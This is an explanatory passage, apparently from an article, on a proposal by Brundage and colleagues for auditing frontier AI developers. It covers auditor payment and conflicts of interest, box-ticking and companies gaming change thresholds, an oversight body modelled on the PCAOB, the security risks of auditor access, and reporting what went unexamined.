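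Brundage and colleagues also argue that paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Certificates that lapse could make this worse, since every new check is another fee that the company can give to a competing auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The researchers wanted progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also when the six companies are due to have hired their own auditors.

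Another objection is that audits will turn into box-ticking, as Power warned about auditing in general. A fixed definition of material change would be easy to exploit, because a company could split a large loss across several updates that each stay below the limit. Comparing every update with the certified version, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, would prevent this, but companies may find other ways around a known rule.

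Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let auditors choose and change the tests. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. They acknowledge that financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and too much attention to procedure.

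Companies may also object that auditors with deep access are a security risk. At least two frontier developers have had research stolen, and each new person with access to the weights or security plans gives them another way to leak. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, using devices it monitors, and dividing the most sensitive material among several people. Enclaves protect weights and test prompts, but they are less useful for interviews and meeting notes, which someone has to hear or read. AI could summarise confidential documents for auditors, who would then need a way to check that the summaries had left out nothing important.

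Under the proposal, auditors would count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The report should also list what the auditor did not examine and why. Customers could then tell whether a company's security passed the audit or the company never let the auditor examine it.
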